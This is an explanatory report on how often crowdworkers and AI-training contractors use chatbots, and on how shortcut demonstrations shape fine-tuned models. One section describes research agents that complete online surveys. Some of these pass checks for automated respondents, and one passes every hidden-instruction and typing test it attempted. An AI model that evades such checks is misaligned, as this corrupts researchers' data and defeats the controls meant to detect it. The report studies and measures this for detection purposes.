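The correction in the Prolific study moved the estimate by only about two points because the classifier made very few errors on the researchers' own examples. In validation it caught over 96.5% of the model-written summaries, and over 99% of those it flagged were model-written. But those summaries came straight from a chatbot, in response to two prompts from the researchers. A worker may use a different prompt, change some words or mix the chatbot's sentences with their own, and nobody knows how many such texts the classifier misses. The human-written examples came from 2019, and people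 may write differently now. If the 9% of summaries flagged among those written without pasting were all false positives, and the classifier caught 97% of model-written summaries, the true share would be about 28%.

The correction also magnifies the uncertainty from sampling, because it divides by $t - f$. With a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 70%, the interval from 25.9% to 40.1% becomes 32% to 54%, even if both rates are exactly right. The false positive rate matters most where few people use chatbots. A classifier with a 5% false positive rate flags 5% of texts on a platform where nobody uses a chatbot.

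### What workers admit

Researchers can ask workers directly, which doesn't require a classifier. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of respondents reported using language models, which almost matches the classifier's estimate for Prolific. But the classifier estimated how many people had used a model for one particular summary, while the survey covered everything respondents had done on the platform.

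When workers do many tasks, the share of workers who have used a chatbot can be much larger than the share of submissions made with a chatbot's help. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, 40% of the participants had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. If everyone took equally many surveys, and 34% of them used a chatbot for one survey in 34, chatbots would have helped with just 1% of submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found about the same share in the ChatGPT histories that workers donated.

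Workers may also hide their use of language models. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, researchers gave the summarising task to another 720 Prolific workers on 23 July 2023. They had asked most of these workers not to use chatbots or had made chatbots harder to use. Afterwards, they asked the workers whether they had used AI tools and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or their account.

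The researchers compared workers' answers about whether they had used AI with two strict heuristics, which catch few people but should rarely be wrong. One flagged workers who finished faster than a person reading 400 words a minute and typing 80 could. The other flagged pasted text that ended in four blank lines, which ChatGPT's website added when a user copied an answer in a certain way. The heuristics caught 31 workers, only 11 of whom admitted using AI.

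The finding that about a third of users admitted using a language model is a poor basis for scaling up self-reports. Applied to the 34% in the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, it would mean that 96% of participants had used one, which is hard to believe. The 31 workers are too few to give a reliable rate, since the result is consistent with a true admission rate anywhere between 21% and 53%. Many had also been asked not to use chatbots, so admitting use meant admitting that they had ignored the request. The speed rule could also flag workers who hadn't used a model but had pasted sentences from the abstract, because pasting is faster than typing.

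Another 31 workers admitted using AI although neither the heuristics nor the classifier had flagged them. They may have used a chatbot lightly and rewritten its answer, in which case the classifier misses some real use.

One group in this experiment, about 80 people, was not asked to avoid language models and faced no obstacle to using them. The estimated share who used them was 27.6% based on the classifier, 15.8% based on self-reports, and 10.9% based on the strict heuristics. Because these figures differ even for the same people doing the same task, comparing a self-report from one study with a classifier's estimate from another can easily suggest a trend where none exists.

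### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly concern surveys, and rely more on browser activity than on writing style. Xu and Malkin, who found the wide gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk, surveyed people about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a language model, who both copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from outside the survey, or who pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions.

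These rules flagged four of the 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of the 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). Because only four people were flagged on Prolific, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too wide to be due to sampling chance. Self-reported use was again lower. None of the 150 Prolific participants in the project's three experiments on that platform admitted using a language model, although the rules flagged five. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of the 49 admitted it.

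The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect who was behind the accounts more than how ordinary workers behave. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of a coordinated group, whereas no Prolific participants did. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, a survey specialist who found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker numbers on Facebook. He concluded that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who wanted the money. Such people have an obvious reason to rely on a chatbot. Xu and Malkin also suspect that some participants who reported using AI had clicked at random.

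The estimates of language model use on Prolific, a third in 2023 and 8% in 2025, come from different tasks, so they don't show that use fell. Summarising a medical abstract, the 2023 task, means working through 400 words of unfamiliar material, while giving an opinion about drones, the 2025 task, takes a sentence or two. A chatbot therefore saves much more effort on the summary.

Crowdworkers still use outside help on longer writing tasks. In Welzel and Vincent's *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 54 people on Prolific wrote about a short story by O. Henry. They received some AI suggestions and were told not to use any other language model. The researchers reviewed pasted text and completion times by hand and excluded seven people, or 13%, for using external tools. They could not independently confirm these judgements, and because outside tools were banned, the 13% is not a rate for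 people free to use them. In explaining the exclusions, the researchers still cited the 33–46% figure from June 2023 as a recent finding.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure from a pilot study on Prolific, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some had certainly used a chatbot, since one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people copy text for many reasons, such as looking up a word, so 45% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. An earlier version of the article, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), presents the pilot as an illustration and not as a new empirical finding.

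Other researchers have compared participants' answers with text from language models and flagged those that were too similar. Xu and Malkin cite two such estimates, about 21% of participants in a set of focus groups and roughly 30% of open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys since ChatGPT's release. These methods depend on guessing which prompts people used. They may also flag people who give the most obvious answer, because language models tend to give it too.

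### Programs that complete whole surveys

All of these studies assume that a person is at the keyboard. However, an AI agent can operate a web browser unsupervised, reading the questions, clicking the boxes and writing the answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that gave coherent answers and passed the usual checks for inattentive or automated respondents. The experiment showed what such an agent can do but did not measure how many are in use. Westwood and Samuel Frederick later used typing speed and pasting to look for signs of AI on one platform, and argued that the contamination was already substantial.

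Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this argument mixes up three different things. People commonly ask a chatbot for help with an answer, which is fairly easy to catch. A further step is an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link. An agent that runs its own account on a platform, builds up a history and gets past the platform's checks is much harder to create, and they argue that nobody has shown one working. They also think Westwood and Frederick's rate is too high, because the pair gave no sign of applying routine quality controls before counting. Prolific employs one of the five critics, and another used to advise the company. Both also worked on the 2023 study of Prolific workers. The journal that published Westwood's articles rejected the reply.

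Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded preprint from April 2026 that tested about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and found that less than 1% were probably not written by a person. Among 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16%. In a trial run, the detection tool had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't check the result because Prolific hasn't released the tool, and pointed out the company's financial interest. Andrew Gordon, the lead researcher, said the flagged responses were so inconsistent that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. When he and his colleagues ran three AI chatbots on the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

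*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough count so far. The researchers put 12 tests for AI into one survey and first gave it to 211 people in person. They dropped tests that many people failed or that hardly any agent failed, which left five. One of these checked for inhuman typing patterns, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. Three commercial agents with simple instructions failed at least one of the five tests every time, compared with 2.4% of the people.

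The table below gives the share of respondents who failed on each of seven platforms. The last column applies the correction derived above, with a false positive rate of 2.4% and a true positive rate of 100%.

| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one test | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
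| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The corrected figures probably still count some people as agents. The 2.4% false positive rate comes from people who took the survey in person, with research assistants nearby and no chance to look up answers, so the rate for people at home is probably higher. Most of the failures on Mechanical Turk came from the typing test alone, which 37% of respondents there failed, and a person who pastes in answers from a chatbot can also fail that test. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance.

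A capable enough agent could also go unnoticed. One expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that passed every test it attempted. Agents whose designers hadn't seen the tests were always caught. The expert's agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when participants earned $1, so using it would lose money on every survey unless such agents became much cheaper to run.

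Tests of this kind may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers, as Zhang, Walatka and colleagues acknowledge. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, generated AI answers to three real surveys and ran existing detectors that look only at the text on them. The detectors easily recognised simple uses of a chatbot but did little better than guessing when an agent played a consistent character through the whole survey. A low count from such a detector may therefore mean that few people use AI or that those who do use it skilfully enough to avoid detection.

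### Why the figures don't transfer to training data

None of these studies measured people writing demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The figure of about a third comes closest, because participants had to write a paragraph of prose. But the researchers wanted to know what people do when they are strongly tempted to use a chatbot and free to do so. They chose summarising partly because chatbots are so well suited to it, and they put no limits on how participants could do it.

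Workers can be just as tempted to use a language model when writing demonstrations. Veselovsky and colleagues expected similar results for any task whose instructions can serve as a prompt, and a demonstration task consists of a prompt. But a data vendor can forbid chatbots, test applicants, employ reviewers and end the contract of anyone it catches using one. The experiments on Prolific suggest that asking workers not to use models, or making it harder to do so, reduces use but doesn't end it. Nobody has measured how much further the threat of losing steady work reduces use, or how much of that effect a tight quota would undo.

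The age of the data also matters. In June 2023 ChatGPT could not yet read images, and workers had to copy text between two windows. Today's models write better, handle more kinds of task and can work directly in the browser. Workers can therefore use them for writing tasks on which a 2023 chatbot would have given an obviously poor answer. People have also had three more years to get used to these tools and form opinions about when using them is acceptable. These changes could push prevalence in either direction, and the platforms differ so much that the newer surveys don't show which effect has been stronger. Mechanical Turk, which produced the highest figures, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

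The share of workers who use a chatbot can also differ from the share of texts written with one. In the summarising studies, nearly everyone wrote one summary, so the two shares were almost the same. On a long project, a writer who saves time can produce more. Suppose 100 people work the same hours for a piece rate. Ninety write by hand and take four minutes per text, while ten paste the prompt into a chatbot and take one minute. In an hour, the ninety produce 1,350 texts and the ten produce 600, so 10% of the writers supply 31% of the dataset. If the project instead gives everyone the same number of prompts, the chatbot users' share stays at 10%. A developer therefore needs to know how much each writer produced, as well as how many used a chatbot.

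## Reports from commercial training-data projects

No data vendor or AI developer appears to have published how many of its contractors use chatbots. Outsiders know about commercial projects mostly from journalists, who have interviewed workers and obtained internal documents. Their reports are good evidence that contractors submitted model-written work on projects for OpenAI and Google and that supervisors knew about it, but they don't establish how common this was.

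### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

OpenAI relies on contractors, many of them hired through data vendors, to help improve ChatGPT. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that several of them had been fired for using AI. He spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, including one that listed more than 10,000 people on such projects. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The admission is the strongest testimony in the article because the contractor had little to gain from it.

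Another contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and lost their jobs for it all the time. Dismissals could seem constant to colleagues even if the dismissal rate were low. If a project with 10,000 contractors dismissed 0.5% of them in a year, 50 people would lose their jobs, or about one a week. The rate of AI use could also be much higher than the dismissal rate, which includes only the people whom reviewers catch.

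Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask one another "Is this AI?" One contractor told Cox that the answer was usually yes. But contractors presumably post only texts that already look suspicious, and the answer is only a colleague's opinion.

Some contractors review other contractors' work, partly to catch AI use. Their written instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, or to use detection tools, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs such as repetitive words, too many dashes and very fast completion. They must not tell the contractor why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. These rules show that the project operators treat AI use as a routine problem, but they may also make it hard for a contractor wrongly suspected of using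 AI to answer the charge.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a vendor that hired 30,000 people in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A Mercor spokesperson told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The statement didn't include the number of people removed. Mercor sells human expertise, so it has a commercial reason to sound strict. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's excerpt from the article (2026).

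### Ratings and critiques

Much commercial training-data work doesn't produce demonstrations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes an OpenAI project on which hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several of ChatGPT's answers. Contributors to Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, told Nieman Lab that their work involved a lot of fact-checking of chatbots' answers.

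A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better passes on the chatbot's preferences, but doesn't write an answer for the model to imitate. The dismissals are therefore only indirect evidence about demonstrations. They show that contractors will break the rule even when their income depends on keeping it, and some might do the same on a writing project.

Contractors can also give careless or deliberately bad ratings without using a chatbot. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

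A simple calculation supports this doubt. Suppose contractors compare two answers at a time, and a conscientious one picks the better answer in 75% of cases. If a tenth of the contractors choose at random, the overall rate falls to 72.5%. If that tenth always picks the answer they think is worse, it falls to 70%, so contractors still choose the better answer in most comparisons. Other contractors' work is less likely to offset a bad demonstration, because often only one person answers a given prompt.

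### Ideal answers written against the clock

Other commercial projects do collect demonstrations. Josh Dzieza described several in *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. A Chinese version appeared in 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. One of them, a former journalist who went by the name Katya, joined a Mercor project on which hundreds of people were writing sample prompts, an ideal answer to each prompt, and a checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

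Some workers also had to explain every step that led to their ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Workers are probably strongly tempted to use a chatbot for this, because it can produce such text easily and few people would write that way unprompted.

According to the feature, all the data companies strictly forbid workers to use AI. Mercor's workers also had to install Insightful, a program that timed their work to the second and monitored what they did on their computers. The companies said they needed such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating by using AI. Staff at data companies still described keeping out AI-generated material as a constant battle.

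Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding over time, while the time allowed and the pay went down. A retail specialist had to write prompts that a model would fail to answer properly. Her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, gave her prompt to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the new prompt sounded machine-written and, if it did, had the chatbot make it sound more human.

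Her case fits the earlier quota calculation. If the task took eight hours to do well, she would have had to cut that time by 56% to meet the final limit. But she was writing prompts, so her account isn't direct evidence that people also use chatbots to write the ideal answers.

The same pressure led a television writer called Chris to turn off the timer while he read the instructions, so that he would seem faster, and to keep working for free when he passed the limit. Unpaid work of this kind distorts the time records a vendor relies on. It makes an unrealistic time limit look achievable, and could make an honest writer look suspiciously fast to a reviewer who treats speed as a sign of AI.

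Most of these workers asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, and several had lost earlier careers to AI. They may well resent the industry, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, so many of them made similar complaints that the shrinking time limits were probably not confined to one badly run project. It is much less clear how many workers responded by using a chatbot.

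### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed account of poor work at a vendor concerns an older project. In June 2025, Sam Blum reported for the business magazine Inc. on internal documents from Scale AI, which had supplied training data for Google's chatbot. Landymore summarises the report for the news site Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The problems began in March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, and lasted until April 2024. Landymore describes this period as 11 months, but it was at least a year.

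The programme, Bulba Experts, was meant for people with expertise in the relevant fields. Contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The last phrase probably refers to explanations of how the writer had reached an answer. Model-written material was so common that supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT text. The reviewers on OpenAI's projects were later told to avoid all such tools.

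People inside the company wrote the documents at the time to deal with the problem, so the documents are stronger evidence than the dismissals at Mercor. But the definition of spam combines several kinds of bad work, including incorrect information, which someone without the right degree can write in good faith and at great length. Even a complete count of the spam would therefore not show what share came from a chatbot.

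A former queue manager, who had reviewed contributors' work, said there were no background checks and nobody verified that contributors had the degrees the customer required. The manager also recalled that another team once "dumped 800 spammers" on theirs. That number is one person's recollection of the problem's scale, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many people worked on the project. Former contractors said many contributors who submitted spam were still paid, so for them the rejection rate in the earlier piece-rate formula was well below 100%.

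Scale disputed the report. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) also quotes his statement. In it, he doesn't deny that contributors submitted spam, and both sides could be right if Scale received a lot of it and removed most. In a passage that ArnoldIT reproduces, Inc. asked whether Google's data had been harmed but didn't say that it had.

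Another set of leaked files appeared in the same month. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open. Some of the spreadsheets listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "move all cheating taskers". Ticong doesn't say what counted as cheating, which could have meant using a chatbot, sharing an account or claiming too many hours. Other documents named contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned", so at least some of its accusations were wrong.

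These reports came out just after Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale, though OpenAI had begun to do so before the deal. Scale needed to reassure its remaining customers. Many workers had accused it of wage theft, and former workers with unpaid claims had reason to describe it harshly. This is less of a concern with the documents than with the interviews, although whoever leaked the documents may have chosen the most damaging ones.

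### When the account holder isn't the writer

Vendors often advertise their workers' qualifications, but these are little help in judging a text that someone else wrote. According to Landymore, Scale tried to control spam by refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. That would have excluded honest workers as well as spammers. Some of the people it excluded came back through a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

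People can also rent an approved account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Owners of American or European accounts can hire someone in another, usually poorer, country to do the tasks, and the two split the pay. One WhatsApp group for this trade used the name of Remotasks, another Scale platform, though AlgorithmWatch found no sign that the company was involved.

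Someone who works through a rented account has little to lose from a ban and may never have passed the vendor's tests. But AlgorithmWatch's evidence is about the sale and rental of accounts, not the quality of the writing produced with them. Some of the people using these accounts may be as capable as the original holders.

Vendors may also assign the work to people other than the experts they advertise. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a sociologist's summary of the Scale affair on casilli.fr, cites a year-long investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored. The investigation found that thousands of highly qualified people recruited as "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. If so, a customer can't tell from the vendor's list of degrees who wrote its demonstrations.

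### How much reaches a model

A shortcut affects a model only if the text survives review and the developer trains on it. Let $p$ be the share of submissions that are spam and $c$ the share of that spam which reviewers remove. If they never remove good work by mistake, the share of spam in what the vendor delivers is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

If 30% of submissions are spam and reviewers catch 90% of it, about 4% of the delivered texts are spam. If they catch only half, almost 18% are. The public accounts of Scale suggest that the share of spam in submissions was large at times, and the company's reply amounts to a claim that reviewers caught nearly all of it. Neither side has given a number. After delivery, the developer may filter the data again or not use it.

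Secrecy makes the remaining steps hard to trace. Managers on the projects Dzieza describes called the developer only "the client", and workers who found out its name were forbidden by their contracts to tell anyone, even colleagues. Even a writer who admits to submitting a chatbot's answer may not know which model, if any, was trained on it.

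## What a model learns from short and formulaic demonstrations

The fine-tuning loss doesn't measure how much care went into an answer. Formulaic answers can even have a low loss, because after a few hundred copies of a template the model predicts the next copy easily. In *LIMA* (2023), a study of fine-tuning on a small set of careful answers, Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, did not track the quality of the model's own answers. They chose the best version of their model by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

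### Learning the whole mix

When different writers answer the same kind of prompt differently, the model learns all of their ways of answering, in proportion. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work this out for an ideal case with unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. The loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities equal the average of the writers' answer distributions. Let $H$ be the distribution of careful answers to a prompt, $S$ the distribution of shortcut answers and $p$ the share of shortcuts. The target is

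$$D(y \mid x) = (1-p)\,H(y \mid x) + p\,S(y \mid x)$$

This follows from splitting the expected loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] = \mathrm{Entropy}(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy measures how varied the answers are, and training can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from $D$ and is zero only when the two match. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) describes this objective as "mass-covering", which means the model has to give some probability to everything in the data. If a shortcut makes up 30% of the answers and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, each occurrence adds 13.8 to the loss, compared with 1.2 if the model gives it a probability of 30%.

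Suppose 30% of the demonstrations are shortcuts of 60 tokens and the rest are careful answers of 200 tokens. About seven in ten of the trained model's answers will then have 200 tokens and three in ten will have 60, rather than all being slightly thinner than they should be. Hardly any will be close to the mean length of 158 tokens (0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 60).

The model produces two distinct kinds of answer because it predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations are shortcut answers, and 80% of those open with "There are many reasons why", compared with 5% of the careful ones. After the model produces those words, the probability that the answer continues as a shortcut rises from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035), or about 87%. If both kinds of answer were identical for the first 60 tokens and the shortcut answers stopped there, the model would end its answer at that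 point with 30% probability.

Real models only approximate this. They train on limited data, and what they learn from one prompt affects their answers to others, so they will likely blend the two styles somewhat.

### When shortcuts cluster on certain prompts

The share $p$ can differ from prompt to prompt, and a model can learn the difference if something in the prompt predicts it. Suppose writers never take shortcuts on the easier half of the prompts and take them on 60% of the harder half. The overall share is still 30%. But the model now answers every easy question carefully and gives thin answers to most of the hard ones, which an average over all prompts would hide.

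Krosnick's account of satisficing suggests that shortcuts cluster on difficult questions, where they save people more effort. The evidence for this is weak, however, and Malaviya and colleagues found no more shortcuts on longer passages. Shortcuts can also cluster by subject. If a vendor gives all the tax questions to two people and both use the same template, the model can learn other ways of answering tax questions only from demonstrations on other subjects.

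### Temperature and templates

Developers often adjust a model's probabilities before drawing answers from them. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely.

Sampling from a model at a low temperature can remove mistakes that the writers made. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their ideal case, a model sampled at temperature 1 can't do better than the best person it learned from. A low temperature acts like a majority vote among those people, which can do better than any one of them. The researchers tested this by training small models on the moves of online chess games. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was near zero. A model trained on players rated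 up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

A vote helps when people make different mistakes, but many writers may take the same shortcut, while careful answers can begin in many ways. The table shows what happens to a 30% share of shortcuts if the model chooses its opening in a single step and that opening determines whether a shortcut or a careful answer follows.

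| Temperature | Shortcuts, if all careful answers open the same way | Shortcuts, if careful answers divide evenly among ten openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 64.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 99.3% |

In the right-hand column, each careful opening has a probability of 7%, so the template is the most likely opening at 30%. A low temperature therefore suppresses shortcuts that are rare or varied, but can amplify a template.

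*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) makes the general version of this argument. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and the training data also contains ten bad outputs. One of the bad outputs becomes the most probable answer only if the ten together make up more than a third of the data. A scientific abstract might have $2^{100}$ equally good versions, so a bad share of one in a trillion is more than enough. A perfectly trained model sampled at temperature 1 would still produce the bad text only once in a trillion samples.

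For each of 1,000 prompts, Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable complete answer from several real models. For Alpaca, a model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written answers, the most probable answer was empty for 16% of the prompts, generally the more open-ended ones. For another 46 prompts, it was a placeholder meaning "no output", probably left over from the training data. The researchers didn't study crowdworkers' templates, and ordinary low-temperature sampling may miss the most probable answer because it chooses one token at a time.

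### Llama 2 and preference training

Meta's developers had the same problem with their Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that even proficient annotators' writing varies a great deal, and that a model fine-tuned on it learns this variety, including the worst of the writing. It also reports that preference training gradually removed the worst answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

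One of Meta's methods was to sample several answers to a prompt and fine-tune on the one with the highest score from a reward model. If 30% of a model's answers are shortcuts, the chance that four samples are all shortcuts is 0.8%, so a reliable reward model would leave very few. On a prompt where 95% are shortcuts, the chance is 81%, so there is usually no careful answer to keep. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched people's preferences on 80.7% of the pairs in which they found one answer significantly better, and on 54.7% of those in which they saw almost no difference. It would presumably detect a blatant shortcut more often than a mild one.

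Meta's developers set aside millions of examples from public datasets because they judged that many of these datasets lacked diversity and quality. They got notably better results from a much smaller set of demonstrations written through vendors, and stopped at 27,540 annotations. Touvron and colleagues report that data from different vendors and platforms led to markedly different model performance, although they give no figures and don't say why. The vendors' writers may have differed in effort, but also in skill, instructions or the prompts they chose.

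The developers then compared the human answers with the fine-tuned model's by hand on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones, so they considered moving more of the work from writing answers to comparing them. The mixture argument makes this less surprising, since a model that reproduces its writers' answers in the right proportions should do about as well as the average writer. The result doesn't show whether the writers were careless or the model was good. It also dates from 2023, when models wrote much worse than they do now.

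### Experiments that vary quality and length

LIMA is the best-known argument for using a few careful demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform style, and took the other 50 from an existing dataset, lightly editing some. In a human evaluation, the model beat the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The researchers concluded that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in its earlier, general training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, the harm from short or formulaic demonstrations would be that they teach a poor format to a model that knows enough to give a better answer.

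To isolate the effect of quality, the researchers trained a smaller model on 2,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, either filtered or unfiltered. ChatGPT rated the model trained on filtered answers half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 6. But the filter kept only answers that the site's users had scored highly and that were at least 1,200 characters long, so the experiment varied quality and length together. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to 16-fold made no difference.

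A few examples can have a large effect. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the 1,000 training examples, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Nobody tested whether 30 careless conversations would reduce quality by a similar amount.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and compared it with one trained on LIMA's examples. GPT-4 preferred the Alpaca-trained model's answer in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA-trained model's in 28.3%, and called the rest ties. Another model had given the long Alpaca answers only middling scores for quality. Length isn't the whole explanation, however, because LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca ones.

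These researchers also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 long answers to improve their structure and detail. Training on the rewritten versions raised the model's win rate on a standard test from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its answers became about 4% shorter. This is good evidence that something other than length matters, although one chatbot rewrote the answers and another judged the results, and both may be biased toward the same style. Alpaca's answers also came from a model, so a short answer in that dataset doesn't show that a human writer made little effort.

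Inconsistent style in demonstrations may itself harm a model's performance. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 944 human answers to programming questions, keeping the content but making the style more uniform. GPT-4 rated a sample of the rewrites slightly more helpful than the originals and equally correct. A model trained on the rewrites solved 29.8% of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 26.6% for one trained on the originals. The solutions were checked by running them, so this result did not depend on a judge's taste.

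A dataset that mixes careful answers with shortcuts is inconsistent and contains some poor answers, and both problems could hurt a model trained on it. A dataset written entirely to one template would be very consistent, but Li and colleagues found that consistency did not make up for much lower quality.

### Judges that favour long answers

Many of these results depend on a language model's judgments. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 12 datasets and tested the resulting models in several ways. Two of the datasets were Dolly, written by Databricks employees, and OpenAssistant, written by volunteers. The answers in OpenAssistant were more than twice as long as those in Dolly.

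| | Dolly | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of training answers (tokens) | 91.3 | 212.5 |
| Factual knowledge | 45.6 | 43.3 |
| School mathematics | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 28.4 | 39.6 |
| Questions in several languages | 46.5 | 33.4 |
| Programming | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| Wins against an older OpenAI model, judged by GPT-4 (%) | 13.7 | 58.1 |

The Dolly model did better than the OpenAssistant model on three of the five tests with checkable answers and worse on two. When GPT-4 judged the models' answers, the OpenAssistant model won more than four times as often as the Dolly model. Across the models in the study, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an average answer. The correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4 simply rewarded length, since longer answers to open-ended questions are often more useful.

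People's ratings give a better indication of bias. Wang and colleagues compared a large model trained only on human-written data, much of it very short answers, with a model about a tenth of its size whose training data also included chatbot answers. GPT-4 gave the small model the higher win rate, 48.6% against 43.4%, but the large model did better when 18 researchers and students judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would have underrated the short human demonstrations.

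A judge can also reward good style over a correct answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's examples with one trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model got many of the test problems wrong, yet GPT-4o, acting as the judge, chose its answers more often than the other model's.

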